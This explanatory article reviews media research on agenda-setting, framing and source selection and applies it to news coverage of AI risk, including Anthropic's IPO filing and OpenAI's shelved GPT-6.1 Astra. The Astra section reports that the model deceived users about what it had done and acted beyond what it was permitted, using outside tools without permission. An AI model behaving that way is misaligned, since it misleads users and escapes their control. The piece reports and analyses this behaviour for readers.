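# How business media coverage and expert convenings shape public understanding of AI risk

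## Background: how news can influence what people think about a risk

Public understanding of AI risk is what people who neither build nor study AI notice, fear and know about the harm it could do. These risks range from fraud and job losses to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Few people can inspect an AI company's safety tests themselves, so most depend on journalists, who in turn depend on companies, officials and researchers. Communication scholars have studied such chains since the 1960s, mostly in elections and foreign policy, and researchers now apply their theories and methods to AI.

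Business media, such as the *Financial Times*, are news outlets that report mainly on companies, markets and industry. Their tone may differ from that of the general press. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) cites Dutch research in which business newspapers were generally more favourable to AI than national ones. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. An expert convening is a meeting or joint statement that brings together researchers, companies or officials to discuss AI, such as the summit the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

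### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often doesn't succeed in telling people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. Two journalism professors tested this in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign.

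In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw described interviews with 100 people, picked at random from the voter rolls of five precincts, who had not yet firmly decided how to vote. Interviewers asked them what two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. The researchers also sorted the campaign news in nine newspapers, magazines and evening broadcasts into 15 categories, and separated major items from minor ones by length and position. A television story counted as major if it ran for at least 45 seconds or was one of the three lead stories. The correlation between the news's emphasis and the voters' priorities was +.967 for major items and +.979 for minor ones, where +1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

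Researchers in this tradition usually rank the issues by amount of coverage, rank them again by how often the public names them, and take the difference *d* between each issue's two ranks. For *n* issues without ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)). Suppose there are five issues and the public's ranking matches the newspapers' except that the top two are swapped. The squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or .90. The measure is crude with so few issues. Five of the 120 possible orderings give .90 or higher, so chance alone would produce such a match one time in 24. In a later overview, *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs counts more than 300 studies since Chapel Hill and reports that the vast majority of the correlations are +.50 or higher.

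A close match between news coverage and voters' concerns could have arisen in three ways. Editors may have influenced voters, editors may have followed voters' concerns to keep their readers, or the same events, such as the Vietnam War, may have influenced both. McCombs and Shaw conceded that their correlations did not prove agenda-setting, but they thought it the most plausible explanation. None of the nine outlets originated in Chapel Hill, so the town's opinions were unlikely to have shaped the coverage, and voters had almost no way to follow the campaign except through the media. The first argument is limited because Chapel Hill's voters may have resembled the national audience that the networks were trying to please. The second is stronger, though it holds only for matters that people cannot see for themselves.

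Later evidence fits that restriction. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, described the results of scores of studies as mixed but generally supportive of agenda-setting, especially for issues that do not directly affect most people's lives. AI risk includes issues that people experience directly and issues that they don't. Hardly anyone outside a frontier developer sees a model misbehave in a safety test, but an office worker whose employer brings in a chatbot can compare the news with direct experience.

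News coverage also influences some readers more than others. McCombs explains this by their "need for orientation", which is high when a topic seems relevant to them and they feel unsure about it. In one election study, the correlation between people's priorities and those of newspapers was +.68 among people with a high need for orientation and +.29 among those with a low one. Heavy coverage does not make up for irrelevance. McCombs gives the example of President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, which received saturation coverage but which most Americans declined to treat as a test of how well Clinton governed.

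### Framing

Two newspapers can give an event the same space but leave their readers with different ideas of what happened because they frame it differently. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable in a text, so as to promote a particular reading of it. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its causes, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Entman's example is the cold-war frame in American foreign news, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned their actions as atheistic aggression, and recommended American support for the other side.

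In an invented case, a company called Northgate discovers during testing that its new model has copied passwords from another machine, and it delays the launch by a month while campaigners demand outside inspections. One editor runs the headline "Northgate AI stole passwords in tests, as calls grow for inspectors". Another runs "Northgate loses a month to rivals after its tests catch AI security flaw". In the first headline, the problem is a dangerous product, the cause is the model's own conduct, and the remedy is inspection. The verb "stole" implies that the conduct was wrong. In the second, the problem is lost time, the cause is a technical defect, and the implied remedy is to fix the defect and launch. The company gets some credit for catching it. Both headlines rest on the same facts, but a reader who sees only the second has no prompt to think about regulation. Entman held that such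 omissions may matter as much as what a frame includes.

Entman recounts an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the option with a certain outcome was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it; when the same option was described as leaving 400 people dead, 22 per cent did. News stories rarely differ only in wording, and readers interpret them through their own mental categories. Entman therefore warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced readers. Someone who already distrusts technology companies may see Northgate's delay as an admission of guilt whichever headline they read.

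Scholars disagree about where agenda-setting stops and framing starts. Some treat framing as a "second level" of agenda-setting, in which the news makes particular attributes of an issue more prominent, as well as the issue itself. Weaver and colleagues report that Dietram Scheufele objects to this view because he thinks the two work differently in the mind. In his account, agenda-setting makes a topic easier to recall, while framing changes how people interpret what they hear about it.

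### Source selection and indexing

Frames usually come from people outside the newsroom. Source selection, the choice of which people and organisations a story quotes or relies on, strongly influences which problems and remedies appear in print. In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), Bennett proposed that American journalists "index" the news to the range of views that powerful officials are already voicing. The range widens to include outside critics when officials disagree, and narrows when they agree. Indexing requires no conspiracy, since reporters can regard it as responsible journalism on the grounds that voters elected the officials, not the reporters.

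Bennett tested the idea on *New York Times* coverage from January 1983 to October 1986 of American funding for the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The news stories contained 889 opinions on the policy. Of these, 604 came from the American government's own officers, offices and committees, and 139 from Americans outside government, including opinion polls. In 1986, opponents in the House of Representatives gave way under a campaign that portrayed them as soft on communism. Opposition from outside government then almost disappeared from the newspaper too, although polls had shown that a solid majority of the public opposed the policy.

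That timing is stronger evidence than the totals, because a sudden silence has fewer possible explanations than a preference for official sources. Still, the evidence comes from one newspaper's coverage of one policy. The coders worked from the abstracts in the newspaper's index, and they gave a statement by President Reagan the same weight as one by a grass-roots group. Bennett also limited the hypothesis to everyday policy news in leading news organisations, and expected election coverage to follow other rules.

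Applying indexing to AI also assumes that the executives of frontier developers and a few prominent researchers now play the role of Bennett's officials. This is reasonable, since they hold the information that reporters need. If it is right, critics of AI companies should get coverage when insiders disagree in public and lose it when the insiders fall silent. However, the democratic excuse for deferring to officials doesn't apply to the executives, because nobody elected them.

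### What the research methods can prove

Researchers use content analysis, the systematic coding of many texts, to establish what the news contained. They write down their categories, such as whether an article names a risk and whom it quotes, and have at least two people code the same articles independently. If the coders often disagree, the categories are too vague for the totals to mean much. McCombs and Shaw reported reliability above .90, and Bennett reported .94.

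Raw agreement can make coding look more reliable than it is, though. If two coders each answer "no risk" at random for nine articles in ten, they will agree 82 per cent of the time (.9 × .9 + .1 × .1) without reading any of the articles. Many researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is zero in this example because the coders agree only as often as chance predicts.

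Software can now do much of the coding, and researchers can check its labels against their own. Allaham and colleagues labelled 300 articles by hand, according to whether each described an effect of AI, and compared their labels with those of OpenAI's model GPT-4o before using it to classify all 31,252. GPT-4o scored .82 on F1, which measures how well a classifier finds true cases while avoiding false ones, with 1 as a perfect score. The researchers managed to download only 17.5 per cent of the articles on their list, partly because of paywalls, so their sample may underrepresent business newspapers, many of which charge for access. Content analysis, whether by hand or by software, also cannot show that people read the articles or believed them.

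Gallup has long asked Americans the same question, what is the most important problem facing the country, so researchers can compare the answers with news coverage over time. If coverage in one period predicts opinion in the next better than opinion predicts later coverage, coverage probably changed first. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026), a review of the field, describes such a comparison between American news and Gallup data for 2007 to 2011. Six of nine time-lagged comparisons favoured influence from media to public, two favoured the reverse, and one found influence in both directions. This is modest support for media influence, and it does not answer the objection from Chapel Hill that events may drive both coverage and opinion, with newsrooms simply reacting sooner. Polls that draw a new sample each time also cannot show which individuals changed their minds, so researchers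 have to interview the same people again to find out.

Researchers can establish the direction of influence by randomly assigning what people see. In a survey experiment, they show randomly chosen groups different texts and compare their answers. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, used a similar method in a laboratory with altered newscasts. Residents of New Haven, Connecticut, watched what they believed was the previous evening's news on four successive days. For one group, the researchers had inserted a total of 18 minutes of old stories about weaknesses in American defence. That group ranked defence sixth of eight national problems before the broadcasts and second afterwards, while its rank did not change in the control group. A follow-up experiment found the same kind of effect for defence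 and pollution but none for inflation, which had little room to rise because participants had already rated its importance at 18.5 out of 20.

The groups had only 13 to 15 members each, so the size of the shifts is uncertain. Participants were paid $20 to watch the broadcasts and told not to watch the network news at home. Outside a laboratory, people skip stories, come across competing accounts and forget what they have seen. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, avoided much of this artificiality by recruiting 48 mostly small outlets and randomly choosing the dates on which groups of them published articles on agreed subjects. Over the week, social media posts in the broad policy area rose by about 62.7 per cent of a normal day's volume. The experiment shows that news causes public discussion under ordinary conditions,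 but not what the people who joined in came to believe.

### Awareness, concern and understanding

Awareness is whether people have noticed a risk. Concern is how much it worries them or how high they rank it among other problems, and understanding is whether their beliefs about it are accurate. Someone may have heard that AI could help criminals write malicious software and know a lot about how it works without worrying about it, while someone else may be frightened and badly informed. Gallup's question about the most important problem measures a mixture of awareness and concern, but not understanding.

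Weaver and colleagues recount that between 1992 and 1994, the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2 per cent to more than a third, while official statistics showed crime falling. Concern correlated with the pattern of newspaper coverage (+.70), and slightly more strongly with stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person (+.78). These correlations don't establish whether coverage raised concern or concern prompted coverage, but the falling crime rate makes it hard to argue that Texans and their newspapers were both just responding to more crime.

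News can also change people's factual beliefs without changing their attitudes. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, to compare the effects of true and false versions of the news. They ran four experiments, on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity, each with more than 3,000 participants. Which version people read had a large effect on what they believed the facts to be, but approximately no effect, at least in the short term, on their political attitudes or policy preferences.

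Understanding is the hardest of these outcomes to measure, because researchers need to know the correct answer to test it. In the German experiments, they could check whether readers knew that crime in Germany had been decreasing. There is no agreed answer for the probability of an AI catastrophe, since experts disagree widely. Researchers can still ask whether people know that experts disagree, or whether they know facts on the public record, such as which safety tests the law requires a company to run.

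## How reporters choose AI stories and sources

Companies, researchers and campaigners produce far more material about AI than any newsroom can publish, so a reporter who proposes a story has to explain why it should run today. Reporters usually point to a news peg, the event or announcement that provides the occasion for a story. Frontier developers create many of these pegs. When a company launches a product or raises money, it chooses the date and supplies most of the facts. It also chooses when to file documents with a securities regulator, but the law dictates some of their contents. A company's opponents can create a peg by suing it, and insiders can create one by leaking information or resigning. Those insiders may want to talk about exactly what the company would prefer to leave out.

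Before a planned launch, a company may brief selected reporters under embargo, which means they receive the details early and agree not to publish before a set time. This can improve the reporting, because a reporter with only twenty minutes will mostly rewrite the announcement, but one with two days can read the technical documents and think of awkward questions. However, the company decides whom to brief and what to show them. The reporter then looks for outside comment, often from people who haven't used the product and can only react to a description of it. Many people read only the headline, which is usually written last.

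### One filing, two sets of headlines

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, the frontier developer of the Claude models, filed an S-1, the document that American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. In it, the company must tell investors what could go wrong. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported for the Associated Press that risks took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, a rival. They ranged from losing key staff to AI systems that could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, a story for the news site Axios, included a chart showing 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section and 15,600 in that of Meta, the owner of Facebook.

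Most reporters focused on the most extreme risks on the list. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, told readers of the business magazine *Fortune* that the company saw possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its own technology. Bloomberg used the same phrase in its headline, *Anthropic Warns of "Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity" Ahead of IPO* (2026), and the *Deccan Chronicle*, an Indian newspaper, ran the story the next day. American broadcasters highlighted the length of the risk section, in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A page count suits a reporter on deadline because anyone can check it quickly, but it is a poor measure of danger. Lawyers have good reason to make these sections thorough, partly to protect the company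 from shareholders who might later sue over a risk that nobody mentioned.

A week later, on 2 November, Anthropic amended the filing to add its third-quarter results. The same *Fortune* reporter covered the amendment, this time with a headline about money. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported revenue of $17 billion and a return to an operating loss. Other outlets' headlines also focused on finances, including MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) and Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026). The results were new and the warning about humanity was a week old, which is enough to explain why AI safety dropped out of these headlines, even if no editor was hostile to the subject.

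The comparison is unusually clean because the news peg changed while the company, the filing and, at *Fortune*, the reporter stayed the same. However, it covers only headlines, and a financial story may still include a paragraph on risk near the end.

Information that a company has not published can lead to an equally financial story, because leaks bring AI risk into the news only when the leaked material is about risk. In mid-October the *New York Times* reported revenue figures that Anthropic had shown to investors. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, calculated from these figures that revenue had risen by $5.2 billion in the third quarter, after a rise of $6.8 billion in the second, and that the company had barely grown between July and September. The disclosure was unofficial and unflattering, but both it and the commentary that followed were about money.

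### A launch that did not happen

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in the *Wall Street Journal* on 28 September 2026, reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. OpenAI may have resisted the story, accepted it or offered it. It looks like a story that a company would try to prevent, but OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, gave Zeff an interview.

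Jain said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. If OpenAI had released it, those abilities would have been the obvious subject for reporters, and the test results might have been a paragraph near the end. Because OpenAI cancelled it, the test results became the main story.

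Even so, Zeff introduced the risk partly as a commercial problem. The opening sentence calls the decision a sign that misbehaviour by AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) "could stymie the industry's rapid progression". This angle suits a business newspaper, whose readers want to know whether products will arrive on time. In Entman's terms, Zeff defines the problem as delay as well as danger.

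Within eleven hours, three other outlets had each given the decision a different headline. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, used the company's own phrase on the entertainment-industry site TheWrap. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, emphasized the model's conduct on the technology site Engadget. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, described that conduct far more harshly on Android Authority, a site about phones. TheWrap's headline gives OpenAI some credit for having a standard, while Android Authority's makes the model sound like an employee guilty of misconduct. Jain's account was more specific than TheWrap's headline and milder than Android Authority's.

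Because Engadget credited the *New York Times* for its information and Android Authority credited the *Journal*, much of the difference between their versions and the originals was in the wording. According to the data attached to Engadget's page, Moon both pitched the story and approved its headline. So at some sites, one person makes several of the choices that a large newspaper divides among reporters and editors.

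### The British baseline

These cases from 2026 do not show how often company events set the agenda. The standard measurement comes from *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), a study of eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements or initiatives. The examples in the institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation. The outlets also regularly covered promotional events, start-ups, investments, buyouts and conferences. Elon Musk appeared in 12 per cent of the articles.

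Industry supplied 33 per cent of the unique sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. This was nearly twice the academics' share of 17 per cent and six times the government's share. The press release describes the 33 per cent as a share of articles, but the researchers' later work describes it as a share of sources. If "unique" means that each person counts once, the figure understates the presence of people whom reporters quote repeatedly.

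Brennen and colleagues objected more to how journalists handled executives' claims than to the number of executives in the coverage. Outlets regularly presented AI as a competent answer to public problems, including cancer, renewable energy and coffee delivery. Journalists rarely asked whether it was the best answer or acknowledged that its effects were in dispute. The researchers thought this treated AI as a private commercial matter and made public action seem less relevant. Politics also influenced the choice of subjects, with right-leaning outlets emphasising economics and geopolitics and left-leaning ones emphasising ethics, including discrimination and privacy. Brennen linked the pattern to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting, which leave general reporters to cover a subject they have little time to learn.

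The study's title accurately describes the news pegs but slightly overstates industry's presence among the sources, since two-thirds of them came from outside industry. A story can also have an industry peg without taking an industry viewpoint. Every story about Anthropic's warning of existential risk, for example, would count as pegged to a company announcement, although few companies would normally choose that headline. The 60 per cent figure shows how often industry prompted the coverage, but finding out who benefited requires a separate reading of the articles.

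Researchers in Canada found much the same. Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that established Canadian outlets covered AI more as business news than as science, with very few critical voices. Nielsen co-authored the British study and so is not a neutral judge of whether it holds up, but a separate team did the Canadian research.

### Which academics reporters call

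Academics seem a natural counterweight to executives because they know the technology and have no need to sell it. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* therefore looks more closely at the academics who appear in the news. Its researchers used Google Scholar to find the 150 most cited AI specialists with university email addresses in Britain and another 150 in the United States. They then searched articles published by 34 British and 80 American outlets from September 1980 to September 2019 for each name alongside words related to AI.

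Forty-nine of the 300 academics, or 16 per cent, had an industry affiliation. They accounted for 64.8 per cent of the news mentions but only 18.3 per cent of the academic citations. After adjusting for field, length of career, gender and citations in a statistical model, the researchers estimated that academics with an industry affiliation received on average 34.6 times as many mentions as others in Britain and 20.6 times as many in the United States. They warned that these estimates were very uncertain, and simple averages from their figures give smaller ratios, about 8.5 in Britain and 10.7 in the United States. In the same model, they detected no relation between how often other scholars cited academics and how often news outlets mentioned them.

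The ten most mentioned academics received 76.9 per cent of the mentions in Britain and 70 per cent in the United States, while more than half of the sample in each country received none. Only 18 of the 300 academics were women.

Interviews with British technology journalists help explain this. One estimated receiving at least one email about AI every day. Some reporters said they regularly wrote stories from press releases, though others strongly denied it. Finding a new source takes time, and the source may not be useful on the day, so reporters go back to people who have already given them quick, clear quotations. One admitted that "you kind of stick to them for maybe too long". Reporters at tabloids and online outlets also had traffic targets, and some reused quotations that other journalists had gathered, which one tabloid reporter described as close to stealing. An academic quoted in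 one article can therefore appear in several more without being interviewed again.

Technology companies have recruited many prominent academics, often letting them keep their university posts. These professors may have been famous before they joined, so the figures do not show that a company contract makes a professor famous. The count also includes people the news is about, not only those who comment on it. A professor who runs a company laboratory will be mentioned whenever the laboratory announces a result, even if no reporter wanted an independent opinion. The figures do establish that a university title in a news story has been weak evidence of independence. Readers need to know about the company tie, but the researchers did not measure how often articles mentioned it.

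### Whether industry's dominance has held

Later researchers have counted voices in other ways, and their results are less one-sided. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) covers 1,588 articles from one quality newspaper and one tabloid in each of four countries: the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The articles date from November 2020 to November 2022, ending about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Coders marked each interpretation of AI in an article and recorded who had voiced it.

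Journalists voiced 62.6 per cent of the 6,841 interpretations themselves. Companies and other economic actors voiced 13.4 per cent, scientists 11.5 per cent and politicians 3.2 per cent. The researchers had predicted that mainly economic actors would comment on AI, well ahead of scientists and politicians, but concluded that the evidence did not support this prediction.

However, much of the apparent fall since 2018 comes from counting journalists as speakers. Without them, economic actors account for 36 per cent of interpretations, close to the 33 per cent of sources in the British study. The share of scientists differs more, at 31 per cent compared with 17 per cent for academics in the British study. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different countries and counted different things, but it suggests that companies' share changed little while scientists' share rose closer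 to it.

The study also shows that automated counting can mislead. When Zai and colleagues used software to identify the actors, politicians came first with 32.8 per cent and journalists fell to 14.6 per cent. The software looked for names that were the subject of a sentence, so it counted a president whom the article merely mentioned and missed most journalists, who seldom name themselves in their own articles.

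Executives also do not completely fill the role of Bennett's officials. Officials voiced 68 per cent of the opinions in the *New York Times*'s coverage of the contras, about twice the share that economic actors have here when journalists are excluded. Zai and colleagues suggest this is because events drive the debate about AI, with no election or parliamentary vote to organise it, which gives journalists more room for their own interpretations.

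In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined 208 articles mainly about AI, published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. Someone associated with a company appeared in 155 of them, and an expert, researcher or programmer from outside companies appeared in 134. Politicians and officials appeared in 35, former company employees in 32 and activists in 8.

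They also asked whether the people cited had a stake in the product under discussion. This is a better test of independence than an employer's name, because a university researcher who is developing a system, or hopes to attract funding for it, has a stake even without a company salary. In 52 articles, a quarter of the total, the only people cited had a stake, and those articles tended to be more favourable. Another 115 cited both people with a stake and people without one.

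| Study | What the researchers counted | Companies | Academics or outside experts | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and colleagues | Unique sources | 33% | 17% | 5–6% |
| Zai and colleagues | Interpretations of AI, leaving out those by journalists | 36% | 31% | 9% |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Articles with at least one such source | 75% | 64% | 17% |

Companies rank first in every row, but they never supply most of the individual voices, so "dominance" seems too strong a word for their lead. The newer counts also cover only speakers, so they don't show whether company announcements still prompt nearly 60 per cent of articles.

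All three sets of articles predate ChatGPT. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, studied how the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* covered generative AI, including whom they quoted. The newspapers wrote most often about societal and economic effects. They attributed ethical problems to society-level causes, and called for society-level remedies, more often than they held individuals responsible for causing or solving them. These findings suggest that elite coverage does not treat the harms simply as the result of careless users. But they concern subjects and responsibility, so they do not show whether company sources have become more or less prominent since 2022.

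### The case for company sources, and against it

The best argument for quoting companies is that they have facts outsiders lack. No outsider could have told Zeff how GPT-6.1 Astra performed in OpenAI's internal tests. Some company statements also deserve more trust than others. Jain admitted that a product had become worse, which a company has little obvious reason to invent. Anthropic could face legal claims if its filing misleads investors, a risk that is much lower for a promotional blog post.

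Reporters who keep their distance from technologists can also get things wrong. Nielsen recalls that Zachary Lipton, then a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, dismissed media coverage of AI as "sensationalised crap", and says many computer scientists in private companies complain of an obsession with killer robots. Nielsen thinks research on AI coverage as a whole contradicts them, since most studies find it positive and led by industry. The critics could still be right about individual articles, and an expert who catches an error before publication is useful no matter who employs them.

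A company that holds all the facts can choose which ones to release. Even an embarrassing disclosure may help it. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model, for example, suggests that the company has standards and applies them. Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers", and Ortutay observes that Anthropic presents the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks. In that setting, a warning about catastrophe can also be an argument for buying the shares. Companies also influence the vocabulary. OpenAI calls the question of whether a model stays within what its user has allowed "scope authorization", which sounds much calmer than "accessed apps without permission".

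The two sides are partly talking about different claims. A company knows what its model did in a private test, and others usually don't. But its executives have no special authority on whether the test was good enough, how serious the result is or what the government should do about it, and they have an interest in the answers. An outside expert can help with those questions. CBS News quoted one who said of Anthropic's filing, "This is not an ordinary technology risk." But an outsider reacting to a company's document cannot supply a fact that the company left out.

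Former employees can be valuable sources, but their accounts are hard to check. They know how the company works and no longer depend on it for a salary, though they may have a grievance or a competing business. Vicsek and colleagues found former employees in 32 articles, 18 of which (56 per cent) focused mainly on AI's drawbacks, compared with 37 per cent of all the articles. Part of that difference must come from the events being covered, because reporters tend to call former employees when something has gone wrong.

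### Business newspapers and general newspapers

Business newspapers might be expected to favour the companies they cover more than general newspapers do. Vergeer's Dutch comparison, cited by Allaham and colleagues, fits that expectation, as do American figures. Vicsek and colleagues found that benefits outweighed costs in 58 per cent of the *Wall Street Journal*'s articles, 38 per cent of the *New York Times*'s and 29 per cent of the *Washington Post*'s. The *Journal*, the most favourable of the three, also published the most articles about AI, 100 of the 208 studied.

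Sampling error is unlikely to explain so large a difference, but the cause is less certain. The *Journal* is both more right-leaning and more focused on business than the other two newspapers, and the two influences cannot be separated using one American business paper. The British study found that right-leaning general newspapers also emphasised economics. The Dutch result makes a purely American political explanation less likely. Subject matter could also explain the difference, since a newspaper for managers will run more stories about companies using AI to save money, which almost by definition include benefits. The *Journal* did emphasise economic benefits noticeably more than the other two.

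Coverage that is favourable on average can still include hostile stories. During the year that Vicsek and colleagues studied, the *Journal* ran articles mainly about exaggeration by AI companies, and four years later it published Zeff's report on GPT-6.1 Astra. Both kinds of story gave investors a reason to doubt a product, which business readers will want to know about even if they have no interest in AI safety.

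## How AI risk is framed in the news

Zeff's report on GPT-6.1 Astra presented a deceptive model partly as a delay for the AI industry. Another reporter working from the same interview could have written about the danger to users or the case for government inspectors. Researchers classify these frames in different ways. Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, identified six narratives in English and Spanish news from 2019 to 2024, among them surveillance, technology as business, and AI versus humans. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an earlier list of four, which separates existential risk from immediate risks to society. A workable list for stories about risk has six frames, several of which can appear in one article: a race, commercial opportunity, job loss, everyday harm, loss of control, and regulation.

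### Six common frames

The race frame is so familiar that readers may no longer notice it. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026), published in *Fortune*, applied it to a company's sale of shares. In this frame, the problem is falling behind, and the blame goes to slow managers or, when the competitors are countries, to governments that invest too little or regulate too much. The remedy is to go faster, which makes time spent on safety testing look wasted.

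Three days before it published Pejic, *Fortune* ran a headline about a voice-over artist who "earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice to AI companies". The headline uses the commercial opportunity frame, in which the problem is income that readers are missing, readers are responsible for earning it, and the remedy is to sign up. The same facts could support a gloomier story, since a cloned voice may do work that other actors used to be paid for.

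In May 2025 Axios headlined its interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, *Behind the Curtain: A white-collar bloodbath*. The headline refers to mass unemployment among office workers but doesn't identify who is responsible. If a writer names the technology as the cause, job losses seem unavoidable, and the obvious remedy is to help people retrain. Naming the employers who choose to replace their staff instead presents the losses as decisions that a union or a parliament can contest.

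Everyday harm is injury that particular people suffer now. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents in the news, and in December 2026 it listed an Italian case as "AI-Generated Deepfake Images of Minors Circulated in Gragnano School". The headline doesn't identify who made the images, who shared them or whose software produced them. Readers who blame a pupil will expect the school or the police to act, while those who blame the software company will want stricter rules. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* argues that blame too often ends with the user, which spares companies questions about weak guardrails, the limits meant to stop a system from causing harm. This criticism doesn't seem to fit all elite coverage, since Lee and Park found more emphasis on society's responsibility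 than on individuals'.

In the loss-of-control frame, the problem is a system that its makers cannot reliably direct or stop. The *Wall Street Journal* used it in the headline "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction", quoted by Shen (2026) in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*. The remedies range from better technical safeguards to a halt in development. Responsibility is harder to assign because the system itself seems to be misbehaving. Another *Journal* headline, "Microsoft Puts Caps on New Bing Usage After AI Chatbot Offered Unhinged Responses", blames the chatbot and credits Microsoft with restraining it, although Microsoft had released it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* cites a warning that debates about AI risk can mistake a machine's autonomy for that of the people behind it. Such wording may also influence readers, since Petersen and Almor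 (2025) report in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* that describing AI as an agent affects whom people hold responsible.

Stories about regulation present the lack of outside control as the problem. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, discussed a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, and a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body that would test models across the industry. In this framing, responsibility lies with companies that decide alone what is safe and with governments that have let them, and the remedy is an outside check. Siegler kept the racing metaphor but used it to describe a more cautious period, comparing the summer of 2026 to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake.

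### How the balance changed

Before about 2015, American newspapers published little about AI, and what they published was mostly positive or mixed. In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) analysed a sample of 399 articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" from five newspapers, published between January 2009 and mid-September 2018. The main topic was business and the economy in 35 per cent of the articles, science and technology in 24 per cent, and politics and policy in 12 per cent.

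Overall, articles that mentioned only benefits (24 per cent) were about as common as articles that mentioned only risks (22 per cent), but business coverage was much more positive about AI than political coverage. Among articles mainly about business, 51 mentioned only benefits and 15 only risks. Among those mainly about politics, 6 mentioned only benefits and 16 only risks.

The students also rated how specifically each article described a risk or benefit. Misuse, ethical problems, job losses, privacy and technical shortcomings all scored higher than any benefit. Threats to human existence and runaway AI scored low. Articles about these threats can make readers aware that some people fear extinction, but they do little to explain how it might happen.

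The number of negative articles rose towards the end of the period, and ethics came up in 27 per cent of the 2018 articles, compared with 8 per cent of those from 2017. The sample contains only four articles from 2009, so the trend mainly reflects the last two or three years. It also largely reflects the coverage of the *New York Times*, which supplied between 59 and 67 per cent of the articles from which Chuan and colleagues drew their sample, depending on which of the study's inconsistent totals is right.

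Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, found a similar turn in a larger collection of 3,098 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and Gizmodo, dated January 2010 to May 2021. Their software gave extra weight to words that were frequent in one article but rare in the others, then grouped articles with similar words. The researchers labelled each of the 14 groups based on its top ten words. The number of articles in the group labelled "A.I. & Governance" rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. In a check on 210 articles, human coders agreed with the software's groupings 90 per cent of the time.

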